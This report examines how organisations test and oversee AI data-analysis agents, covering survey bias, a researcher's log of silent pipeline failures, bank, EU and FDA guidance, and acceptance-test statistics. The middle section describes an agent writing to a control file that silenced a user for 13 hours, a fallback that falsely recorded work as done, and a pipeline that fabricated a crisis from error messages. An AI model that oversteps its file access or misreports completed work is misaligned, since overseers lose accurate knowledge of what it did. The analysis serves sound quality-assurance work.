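Accounting Today describes a pattern of overconfidence across the surveys it cites. Parseur found that 88 per cent of US business leaders were confident in the data feeding their analytics and AI systems, although 69 per cent at least sometimes found errors in data taken from documents. OneStream found that executives second-guessed their data, and Schellman found that many who expected to pass an AI compliance audit did not call their governance mature. Each company is paid to fix the weakness its survey found. Parseur, for example, sells software that extracts data from documents.

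A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing any numbers, by choosing the questions, the people to ask and the result to put in the headline. Workiva also asked executives which software they would still need as AI agents become more autonomous, and 45 per cent chose tools for traceability and audit. All four sponsors had a reason to look for a gap between confidence and control, so the agreement between their surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if their interests differed.

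The sponsor's interest probably inflates the number of problems reported. Self-reporting can raise or lower it, because executives don't know about undetected errors and may not want to admit the ones they know about, but may also repeat a story about an incident in another department. These influences don't reliably cancel out, so subtracting a few points can't correct a figure.

A large sample doesn't solve this problem, but a small one makes it worse. Aalto University's *SWAI Seminar April 2026* (2026), which rates academic research above industry reports for transparency and rigour, lists a KPMG survey with only 100 respondents. Even if KPMG had chosen them at random, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

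### OpenAI's account of its own agent

A company that describes its own data analysis agent also has an interest in the result, but it can at least describe procedures instead of opinions. OpenAI, for example, tests its in-house agent with stored questions. If an update makes the agent start counting cancelled orders as revenue, a stored question about revenue should expose the change before employees rely on the new version.

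The benefits are less certain. Heavy use of the agent shows only that people find it convenient. The value of the hours it saves depends on how often it is wrong, and OpenAI's account does not include that figure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a query saves three hours and a proper check takes one. If one answer in ten is still wrong after the check and each takes ten hours to put right, errors take up another hour per query on average. The net saving is then one hour instead of three, and it falls to zero if one answer in five is wrong.

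Other organisations can copy OpenAI's testing procedure, but they should not assume that they will get the same benefit. Before accepting a supplier's account of similar testing, a buyer should ask how many stored questions the test uses, what share the agent's current version answers correctly, and how many errors users have reported since release. It should also ask who wrote the questions, because a team that knows its agent's weaknesses can unintentionally write questions that avoid them.

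### How an error message became a news story

Some AI failures become public. For example, IT Brief UK mentions British reports that were withdrawn because they contained false material. But readers can't tell from a withdrawal alone which check was missing. Someone has to trace the failure to its cause and publish the result.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, did this for 22 failures in a single system between April and June 2026. The system is a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, built and runs. It collects notes and other material, analyses it in about 40 scheduled jobs, and sends the results to a messaging app. It is smaller than a company's reporting system but works in a similar way, with each job relying on the output of earlier ones. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks, which kept passing during most of the failures.

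The strangest failure began in a nightly job that looks for common themes in about 290 notes:

1. One note contained a malformed character, which cut off a request to the AI model partway through. The request failed with an error message.
2. The program saved the error message in the place where it was supposed to save findings from the notes.
3. In the next step, a model received a collection of these error messages and the instruction to find themes in them.
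4. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

There was no crisis, but the job used whatever the previous step had saved, and nothing checked whether that was findings or error messages. Wu made the most important repair, a small change that sent the error messages to a separate channel so they could no longer be mistaken for data.

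A retailer's system could fail in the same way. If the download of July's sales fails and the error text ends up in the sales file, an agent asked to comment on the month might explain a slump that never happened. Someone has to check that the file contains July's sales, because checking the agent's reasoning would not help much when that reasoning may be sensible for the input it received.

### Failures that looked like success

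In another of Wu's cases, an AI model was supposed to write a weekly review. When the request to the model failed, a simple backup program sent out leftover headings as if they were the review. It also recorded that the model had done its work, because it recorded this regardless of what had happened. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. No check compared the status record with the review itself.

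The closest case in the log to an agent damaging data began when the agent finished a task and saved a note in HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary notes file, but the surrounding software used it as a control. Once the file had anything in it, the software instructed the model to answer with a short code when nothing needed attention, then removed the code before sending the reply. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed. Wu then blocked the agent's general file tools from writing to such files. A company that gives an agent write access to a table should first find out which other systems read that table.

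In the longest case, a backup failed for 60 days because the operating system had denied it access to an external drive. The tools Wu used to investigate were also denied access, and their empty output was recorded as normal. Data analysis agents can easily run into the same problem. An agent without permission to see the northern shops' returns may get an empty result and report that the North had no returns. The system should record "no access" and "no rows" separately.

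Wu also found that 67 of the automatic checks had been doing nothing for months. A program was looking for their code in the wrong place, found none, and marked them all as passed. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a fault to test a new check, which failed to detect it. Any organisation whose checks all pass could test them the same way, for example by adding a duplicate order to a copy of its sales data and seeing whether a check flags it.

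### What the 70 per cent figure means

People found about 70 per cent of the silent failures by reading what the system had sent, while software tests found almost none. Wu's log included only failures that had got past the automatic checks, so it left out any mistakes that tests caught before release. The figures are therefore not a fair basis for relying on readers instead of tests.

The log shows that thousands of tests in this system still missed important failures, which a reader had to find. It can't show how many mistakes the tests stopped, so the share of all mistakes that people caught is unknown. If the tests had stopped 500, for example, and a person had noticed 15 of the 22 that got through, that person would have found about 70 per cent of the logged failures but only 3 per cent of all the mistakes.

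The same problem affects Wu's finding that the system's rule-based checks, as they stood before each incident, would not have fully prevented any of the first 15. These incidents were chosen because the checks had passed, so a result close to zero was almost guaranteed. A more interesting finding is that 12 of the 15 involved a type of problem nobody had thought to check for. Checks added afterwards would probably prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring, at least in part, but this is the judgement of the people who wrote those checks.

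Wu acknowledges that the evidence is limited. Wu runs the system with an AI model, Claude, and the two classified the failures without an independent reviewer. Claude also drafted the paper. Wu spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, which few busy managers do, and suggests that the 70 per cent may reflect an unusually attentive reader. The log is a single case by one author, but the incident reports are public, so other people can check the details.

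It also includes a small real-life trial of one AI checking another. Wu added a model to criticise the previous day's output. The model found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also made errors, once wrongly reporting that a text had been cut off. This fits the mixed results from controlled tests of AI reviewers.

### From known incidents to an error rate

Incidents in use reveal failures that an experiment would be unlikely to include. A researcher planting errors in a report might change a total or reverse a trend, but would probably not think of a control file that silences the agent. Experiments are also shorter than the time an error can go unnoticed in use. The teams who checked published papers with and without ChatGPT had seven hours, while the failures in Wu's log went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In 60 days, a wrong figure can reach more than one of a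 company's monthly reports, so how long an error goes unnoticed may matter as much as how often errors occur.

An error rate, however, is the number of wrong analyses divided by the total number of analyses, and incident reports give neither. Suppose a company produces 1,000 AI analyses in a year and learns that 12 were wrong. The actual number is about 15 if its staff notice 80 per cent of errors, and about 60 if they notice 20 per cent. Both catch rates are within the range found in the experiments with human checkers. A company that has heard of no errors may have an excellent agent, or it may not be checking for errors.

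Better checking will also make the number of known errors rise at first. A manager who treats this as a decline in the agent's performance may discourage staff from reporting problems, which will lower the error count without improving the analyses. To find out whether the agent has got worse, someone has to thoroughly check a random sample of accepted analyses, including those nobody complained about, against the original data.

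An incident log is still worth keeping for the individual cases. Wu recommends that each entry include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. If customers keep finding errors that reviewers approved, the reviewers need better access to the data, more time or different training. If the same analyst finds most of the errors, it would be worth asking her what she looks at.

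## Laws and official guidance on testing and oversight

The checks described so far are mostly voluntary. No AI-specific law in the EU or the UK, and no federal AI law in the United States, requires the retailer to test an agent before asking it about summer sales or have someone review the answer. General law still applies, so a company that sends investors a wrong profit figure can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent that calculated it.

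AI-specific rules mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a loan. Bank and medicine regulators have also published documents on testing, but these are mostly advice.

| Work | Main text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer's analysis of sales or marketing | None written for AI | None |
| Screening job applicants or scoring people's credit in the EU | EU AI Act | Law, but the main duties start in December 2027 |
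| Statistical models at large US banks | Guidance from three federal regulators | Advice |
| AI models and agents at US national banks | Framework for bank examiners | Advice |
| Models at UK banks that use their own models to set capital | SS1/23 | A regulator's expectations |
| AI results in an application to sell a drug in the US | Food and Drug Administration framework | Draft advice |
| Important decisions about the public by US federal agencies | Memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on agencies |
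| Analysis in UK government | The Aqua Book | Guidance |

### When the EU treats an analysis as high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies most systems by what people use them for. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including several ordinary data science tasks: assessing whether a person is creditworthy, pricing life or health insurance for individuals, screening job applicants, and evaluating workers. The credit entry does not cover companies' creditworthiness or systems for detecting financial fraud.

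The same method can therefore be high-risk in one department and unregulated in another. For example, the list covers a regression that predicts each shop manager's performance and helps decide who gets promoted, but not a similar one that predicts each shop's sales.

The Act exempts a listed use from its high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because the system does only a narrow procedural task. An agent that removes duplicate job applications could qualify. The exemption never applies to profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal traits such as performance, reliability or finances. An agent that predicts which applicants will stay longest would therefore remain high-risk.

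The Act puts the heaviest duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. A company that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose can also become a provider, and it may do so without intending to. For example, a manager could upload a spreadsheet of job applicants to a data analysis agent and ask for a ranking, even though nobody had decided to build a hiring system. A lawyer would need to judge whether a single request like this makes the company a provider, but the organisation should at least know when staff make such requests.

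These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review confirms that this date applies to systems used for employment and credit assessment. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2028.

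During the delay, EU data protection law still restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't assume that it escapes the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

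### What the provider and the user must do

Article 14 tells the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

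The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A hiring agent that returns only a ranked list would probably have difficulty meeting this standard, because a recruiter couldn't tell whether it had treated a career break as missing data. However, the article doesn't specifically require access to the code or to intermediate tables, which reviewers in the experiments often needed.

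It also calls for awareness of automation bias, but making people aware of the bias is easier than getting them to resist it. In Virk and Liu's study, marketing staff missed serious flaws despite repeated warnings.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Under these articles and Article 14, a buyer should eventually receive both test results and a system that people can check.

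Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, if it controls the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

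The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's requirements are close to the earlier definition of human oversight, but they don't include time. A company could name a well-trained recruiter as overseer and give her 300 ranked applications to check in an afternoon. A regulator might argue that she lacked the necessary support, but the article doesn't define how much checking is enough.

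### Independent validation at banks

Banks relied on statistical models long before AI models existed, and their regulators have more experience than most in deciding who should check such models. In the regulators' texts, a "model" is a quantitative method, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They advised that the people who validate a model should generally not be its developers or users, and should have no stake in whether it passes. By that standard, a marketing manager who asks an agent for an analysis and reviews it herself is not an independent checker. Although she didn't write the code, she wants an answer and may already have promised it to someone.

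The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. It divides validation into three parts, which a default model illustrates:

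1. Reviewers examine the model's design. They ask why the developers chose these variables, what the model assumes and whether the data suits its purpose.
2. They compare its output with what happened. If it predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and there were 400, it needs correcting or replacing.
3. They keep monitoring it, because a model that worked last year may fail when customers or the economy change.

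A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, the guidance suggests telling users about the model's limitations and restricting or closely watching its use. The bank should also validate products it buys, even if the supplier won't show it the code.

The second part is the hardest to apply to a business analysis. The retailer can compare an agent's forecast for May with May's sales. But if the agent estimates that the campaign raised sales by 5 per cent, no later figure will show what sales would have been without the campaign, so the retailer has to rely much more on the first part to check the estimate.

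Under the guidance, banks should also assess their models together, since several can fail at once if they share data or assumptions. A company that gets all its monthly reports from one agent faces a similar risk, because a wrong definition of revenue could affect every report.

The new guidance is looser than the old one in some ways. It says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its departments. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

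### Generative AI at banks

A footnote in the April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". On a plain reading, if an agent writes a regression and a bank adopts it for lending decisions, the guidance covers the regression, because it is a traditional statistical model, but not the agent. A table of revenue by region would fall outside the guidance whoever makes it, because the definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, so Birch's duplicated order would not count as a model error.

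The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, fills part of the gap with a framework for bank examiners. Its title reflects a September presidential order that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", not a new kind of system. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions haven't changed for now.

The OCC suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority a bank hands over and how much human oversight there is, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. In data analysis, an agent's permission to change a table or send a report can therefore matter more than which model it uses.

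Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework distinguishes two kinds of oversight. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves each output before it is used. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Having a human on the loop works poorly for silent errors, because nothing prompts the monitor to step in. The framework also suggests monitoring rare but harmful failures as well as average performance, and adapting validation to systems whose output varies between runs.

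Like the April guidance, the framework sets no enforceable requirements. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that about 79 per cent of US banks are also supervised by state agencies, and that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles apply to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. One of the five principles is independent validation, with continuing challenge to both the development and the use of a model.

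SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. Its definition of a model allows for outputs in words as well as numbers, and the PRA (2025) told banks in a slide presentation that its expectations cover all types of model, including AI. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the text predates widespread use of generative AI and doesn't explicitly address all its risks. A UK bank therefore has good reason to treat an agent used for important analysis as a model, but has less guidance on how to validate an agent that may answer the same question differently at different times.

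### Matching the evidence to the risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a more detailed method for deciding how much testing is enough. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers many kinds of AI, not only language models, when a company uses them to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and office uses that don't affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), last updated in October, still describes the FDA document as a non-binding draft.

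The framework is for judging whether a model's output is credible for one stated purpose, called the context of use, rather than whether the model is credible in general. The required evidence depends on the model's influence, meaning how much the decision rests on its output compared with other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision.

One of the FDA's own examples concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in a clinic for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to send low-risk participants home. The framework has seven steps:

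1. Define the question. Which participants are at low enough risk to leave the clinic after a dose?
2. Define the context of use. The model predicts each person's risk from information collected before the dose, and the prediction alone decides who goes home.
3. Assess the risk. The model's influence is high because nothing else affects the decision, and the consequences are serious because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help. The overall risk is therefore high.
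4. Plan the evidence. The company describes the model and the data behind it, shows that the data is relevant and reliable, and chooses performance measures. It keeps the test data separate from the data used to develop the model.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

An invented example shows why the last step can't rely on accuracy alone. Suppose the test data covers 1,000 earlier participants, 50 of whom had the reaction. The model would have sent 700 people home, including seven of the 50. It identified 86 per cent of the people who had the reaction, and 99 per cent of those it sent home would have been fine. Those results would be very good for a marketing model, but here seven people would have had a life-threatening reaction at home.

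If the evidence isn't good enough, the company can, under the draft, reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a blood test. It can also collect more data, test more rigorously, build a different model or add a safeguard, perhaps a wearable monitor for everyone who goes home. Or it can change or abandon the proposed use.

The FDA's second main example is a system that checks how full injection vials are. A wrong dose could harm a patient, but the factory also measures samples from every batch, so the system has less influence and the overall risk is lower.

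The retailer could use the same reasoning without completing the FDA's paperwork. An agent's estimate of the campaign's effect needs little testing if it is one of several inputs to an informal discussion, and much more if next year's budget depends on it alone. A human review reduces the agent's influence only if the reviewer might reach a different answer. If she approves almost everything, the agent is still making the decision, and the evidence for its estimate should be as strong as it would need to be without her review.

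### Rules for government analysis

The US Office of Management and Budget issued the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, not private companies. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which ML Strategies (2025) summarises as AI whose output is the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to housing, credit and jobs.

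For these uses, an agency must test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects how it will work in practice. If the agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it can send the system test questions and observe the answers. This is also the most practical method for most companies. The agency must also assess the likely effects on people, monitor the system and train the staff who use it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified some uses or still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Agencies can waive some requirements, and small, temporary pilots may be exempt.

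Reclassifying a use can be legitimate, but the requirements depend heavily on the classification. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management said that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The EU lists tools for evaluating applicants as high-risk. An organisation that works in both places can't assume that both will classify a use the same way.

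The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in 2023, is voluntary and open to any organisation. It groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the retailer's agent, this could mean deciding who is responsible for it, listing what staff use it for and whom a mistake would affect, testing it on those uses, then fixing, restricting or withdrawing it. The framework recommends that the assessment involve people who weren't the system's front-line developers. It doesn't set a required accuracy level or number of tests.

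The UK government's Aqua Book is closer to everyday data science because it applies to all analysis, including simple methods. It followed a failure in 2012, when the Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run the West Coast rail line after finding serious mistakes in its own calculations, which did not involve AI. The book says quality assurance should be proportionate to the complexity of the analysis and the consequences of getting it wrong, so a routine chart might need a quick check by a colleague, while a forecast behind a large contract needs a full independent review.

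The Aqua Book is probably the most useful of these texts as a starting point for the retailer. Under its approach, someone would check the regional totals whether they came from an agent, a spreadsheet or a new graduate. Most of the AI rules would not cover those totals.

### Can an oversight rule make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. These policies typically let a government use an algorithm for important decisions as long as a person supervises it or makes the final choice.

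He cites research suggesting that people can't reliably do the supervision these policies expect. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. He then argues that the policies still make the algorithm look safe, so a government can adopt a tool it might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the output instead of on the agency that chose the tool or the company that sold it.

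The experiments with human checkers support much of the first step, but they do not show that checking is hopeless. Workers in Beck's experiment caught most spelling mistakes but missed most of the figures that broke a definition. Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against spelling mistakes but a poor one against definitional errors, and a rule that simply requires "human review" does not distinguish between them.

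Even capable reviewers need time, and organisations don't always provide it. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture says that staff cuts have made this kind of oversight unworkable (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have also questioned it and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Philip Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Accountability gives senior managers a reason to invest in good checks, but those checks are still needed to find errors such as a duplicated order.

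One reply to Green is that a rule can require proof that oversight works, instead of just requiring oversight. Green proposes something similar. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

This answers the main objection, because a tool would fail if nobody could check it properly. But an agency would have to run experiments with its own staff, and the results might not hold if the model, workload or reviewers changed. A weak test could become another formality, especially if the organisation chose errors that were easy to find. Strict rules might also keep out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the current process, so the evidence should include how well people do the job without it.

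Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask a provider for evidence of that. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends assessing the oversight process as well as defining it. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could appoint a trained reviewer and document the role without knowing whether the reviewer would notice a wrong total.

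## Designing an organisation's own acceptance test

In an acceptance test, an organisation evaluates a model on its own tasks and data against a pass mark set in advance. No law sets this pass mark for a retailer, so the retailer has to work it out from how much mistakes would cost.

Suppose the retailer is considering a data analysis agent to answer staff questions about past sales, produce monthly forecasts, and estimate whether discounts bring in extra sales. The retailer's figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

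### Finding tasks with known answers

Most of the test can come from the retailer's own files, as long as nobody has published the answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends using private questions and testing under the conditions of real use. The agent should therefore get requests in the words a shop manager would use, and work on the real tables, including the outdated ones nobody has deleted.

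To test a model on sales queries, an organisation can draw requests at random from last year's log. The recorded answers may be wrong, so two analysts should independently redo them. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) found a wrong answer in a test's answer key only because a result looked implausible, after every automatic check had passed.

For forecasts, the retailer can withhold all data after 30 April, ask the model to predict May's sales and compare the prediction with actual sales. It should use recent months, because the model's training data may include information about older ones. It also needs the forecasts its staff made at the time, since an error of 8 per cent is a good result if the current method's error is 12 per cent.

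The question about discounts is harder, because no record shows what customers would have bought at full price. An analyst can instead create data with a known effect by taking sales records from a period without discounts, marking the busiest shops as if they had offered one, and adding 5 per cent to those shops' later sales. An agent that simply compares these shops with the others will report a much larger effect, because they already sold more. Some versions of the data should have no added effect, to test whether the agent finds one anyway. Łabędzki and colleagues similarly planted bad deliveries in a simulated supply chain.

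Passing this test shows that the agent can recover an effect when the analyst knows how the data arose. Neither the test nor the agent's output shows whether the retailer's real discounts meet the same conditions. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) gives the example of a subscription company testing a discount on annual plans. The first analysis finds that the discount cut the cost of winning a customer by 4.2 per cent, which is not statistically significant. After three reasonable-sounding changes, such as leaving out customers who came through resellers, the fourth analysis finds a highly significant cut of 10.3 per cent, and the team reports only that result.

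Ashton proposes three steps before the AI runs anything. The analyst writes down what the method needs from the data, checks whether the data provides it, and commits to one main analysis and to the findings that would make her distrust it. For example, if a retailer wanted to compare shops with and without a discount, she would plot both groups' sales for the months before the discount began. If sales were already diverging, the comparison couldn't isolate the discount's effect. Ashton hasn't tested whether these steps prevent errors, but they take little time and leave a record that a reviewer can check.

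The retailer should also sort its tasks by how much harm an error would do. The same query can produce a shop's weekly total for a Monday meeting or for a report to the bank, where a mistake could do more harm. If high-harm tasks make up a larger share of the test than of real work, the retailer should reweight the overall score to match the real mix. Suppose the agent gets 3 per cent of sales queries and 15 per cent of forecasts wrong. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 9 per cent, but if four in five real requests are queries, the real rate is 5.4 per cent.

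Staff will probably want to add the trickiest cases they remember. These are useful, as are tasks where the agent should stop, but they need separate scores. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of how to choose test tasks on a limited budget, treats estimating a success rate and finding failures early as separate aims. A random sample is suited to estimating the success rate, while known tricky cases can reveal weaknesses but would make the agent look worse than it is in ordinary use.

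### Fixing the pass mark before the test

A good demonstration is weak evidence that an agent is ready for use. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of model, instructions and task on document work from financial services. In 57, the model got at least one case entirely right in a single run. Only 32 met a stricter standard that required 99 per cent accuracy and, where relevant, consistent answers on repeat runs, genuine citations and a useful statement of confidence.

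The retailer first has to define an error. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged error went from 28 to 97 per cent when only the review standard changed. A supplier's error rate therefore means little unless the supplier also states what it counted as an error. For the retailer, a sales query might count as correct only if it uses the finance team's definition of a sale and matches the known total to the nearest pound. A forecast might count as wrong if it misses by enough to change an order.

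Chance also affects the score, so a result just above the pass mark doesn't prove that the agent meets it. The researchers in *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allow three verdicts. They calculate a 95 per cent interval for the agent's true success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the pass mark, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 90 per cent, this works out as follows:

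| Correct answers out of 100 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 96 or more | Pass |
| 85 to 95 | Inconclusive |
| 84 or fewer | Fail |

An agent that scores 93 may well be good enough, but the test hasn't shown that it is. The retailer can run more tasks or restrict the agent to less important work, but it shouldn't lower the pass mark after seeing the score.

If an LLM judge does the marking, the retailer has to allow for the judge's mistakes too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small sample marked by people to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then adjusts the limit to match. Suppose the judge flags 80 per cent of wrong analyses and 5 per cent of correct ones, and the retailer accepts an error rate of up to 5 per cent. An agent exactly at that limit would have 8.75 per cent of its analyses flagged (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05), so applying the 5 per cent limit directly to the flag rate would reject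 agents that meet it. To pass, an agent's flag rate should be far enough below 8.75 per cent to allow for chance in both the sample marked by people and the sample marked by the judge.

### What 60 correct answers can show

Suppose the agent answers 60 sales queries without an error. If it got 5 per cent of all such queries wrong, it would still have a 4.6 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.95⁶⁰). An error rate of almost 5 per cent is therefore only just ruled out at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In general, after *n* tasks with no errors, the highest error rate that remains plausible is

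1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*.

| Tasks | Highest plausible error rate after no errors | After one error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These limits apply only to the kind of work in the test. If the 60 tasks are split equally between queries, forecasts and discounts, an error rate of up to 13.9 per cent is still plausible for each, even after a perfect score. It therefore makes sense to devote most of the tasks to the kind of work where a low error rate matters most.

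The tasks also have to be a random sample of the requests that staff will make. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The retailer cares about accuracy on the wider population, which is more uncertain because a different sample of questions might have been harder.

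The limits in the table don't hold if the tester keeps testing until the result looks good and then stops, because each extra look is another opportunity to get a good result by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stays valid however often the tester looks. It sets an upper limit on the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate of that chance, without a safety margin, is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks. If 200 tasks reveal duplicated orders nine times and six other faults once each, the chance is roughly 3 per cent. The retailer could then fix the duplicated orders but would have reason to keep testing.

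A retailer without a statistician can avoid this problem by choosing the number of tasks in advance and looking at the result once.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose one agent gets 85 of 100 tasks right and another gets 82. If each agent had its own random set of tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +13 percentage points, so the agent with the lower score could easily be the better one.

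Giving both agents the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two scores on each task. Only tasks on which the agents differ reveal which is better. Suppose two other agents score 88 and 80:

| | Agent B right | Agent B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A right | 78 | 10 |
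| Agent A wrong | 2 | 10 |

The two agents differ on 12 tasks, and agent A wins ten of them. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 per cent of the time, so agent A is probably better. If each agent had been tested on a separate sample of tasks, the same scores would not have been enough to show this.

However, even a paired comparison can't establish that the agent scoring 85 is better than the one scoring 82. Even if the higher-scoring agent got right everything the other did, plus three more tasks, two equally good agents would produce a split that one-sided by chance one time in four. Miller calculates that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference requires about 970 tasks, under fairly favourable assumptions. Few companies have that many cases with reliable answers. With a difference this small, the retailer might as well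 choose the cheaper agent or the one whose work is easier to check.

Comparing several agents raises the chance of a false winner. Four agents make six pairs, so at least one pair may look different by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) likewise finds that claims about rank need both pairing and a correction. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of pairs. For six pairs, this gives about 0.8 per cent, so Agent A's win at 4 per cent would no longer count.

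### More runs or more tasks

Running 60 tasks five times gives 300 results, but less information than 300 different tasks would. If the agent always mishandles returned goods but none of the 60 tasks involves returns, it could still score perfectly on every run.

Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck on its score and is necessary for measuring reliability, but extra runs soon do little to improve the estimate of average accuracy. In an example of Miller's where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from zero to one, a second run of each task reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and six runs reduce it by five-ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The retailer could get that same two-thirds reduction by using three times as many tasks and running each once.

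Tasks that share a cause of failure present a similar problem. If 20 queries all use the same badly documented returns table, an agent that misreads the table may get all 20 wrong, and the retailer will have learned about only one mistake. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the usual formula gave. The retailer should spread its tasks over different tables, months and departments, and group those that use the same table when it calculates the uncertainty.

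### How many errors get past the reviewer

The accuracy test covers the agent alone, but the retailer also needs to know how often a wrong analysis gets past the reviewer. If *p* is the agent's error rate and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of all analyses that are wrong and undetected is

*p* × (1 − *c*).

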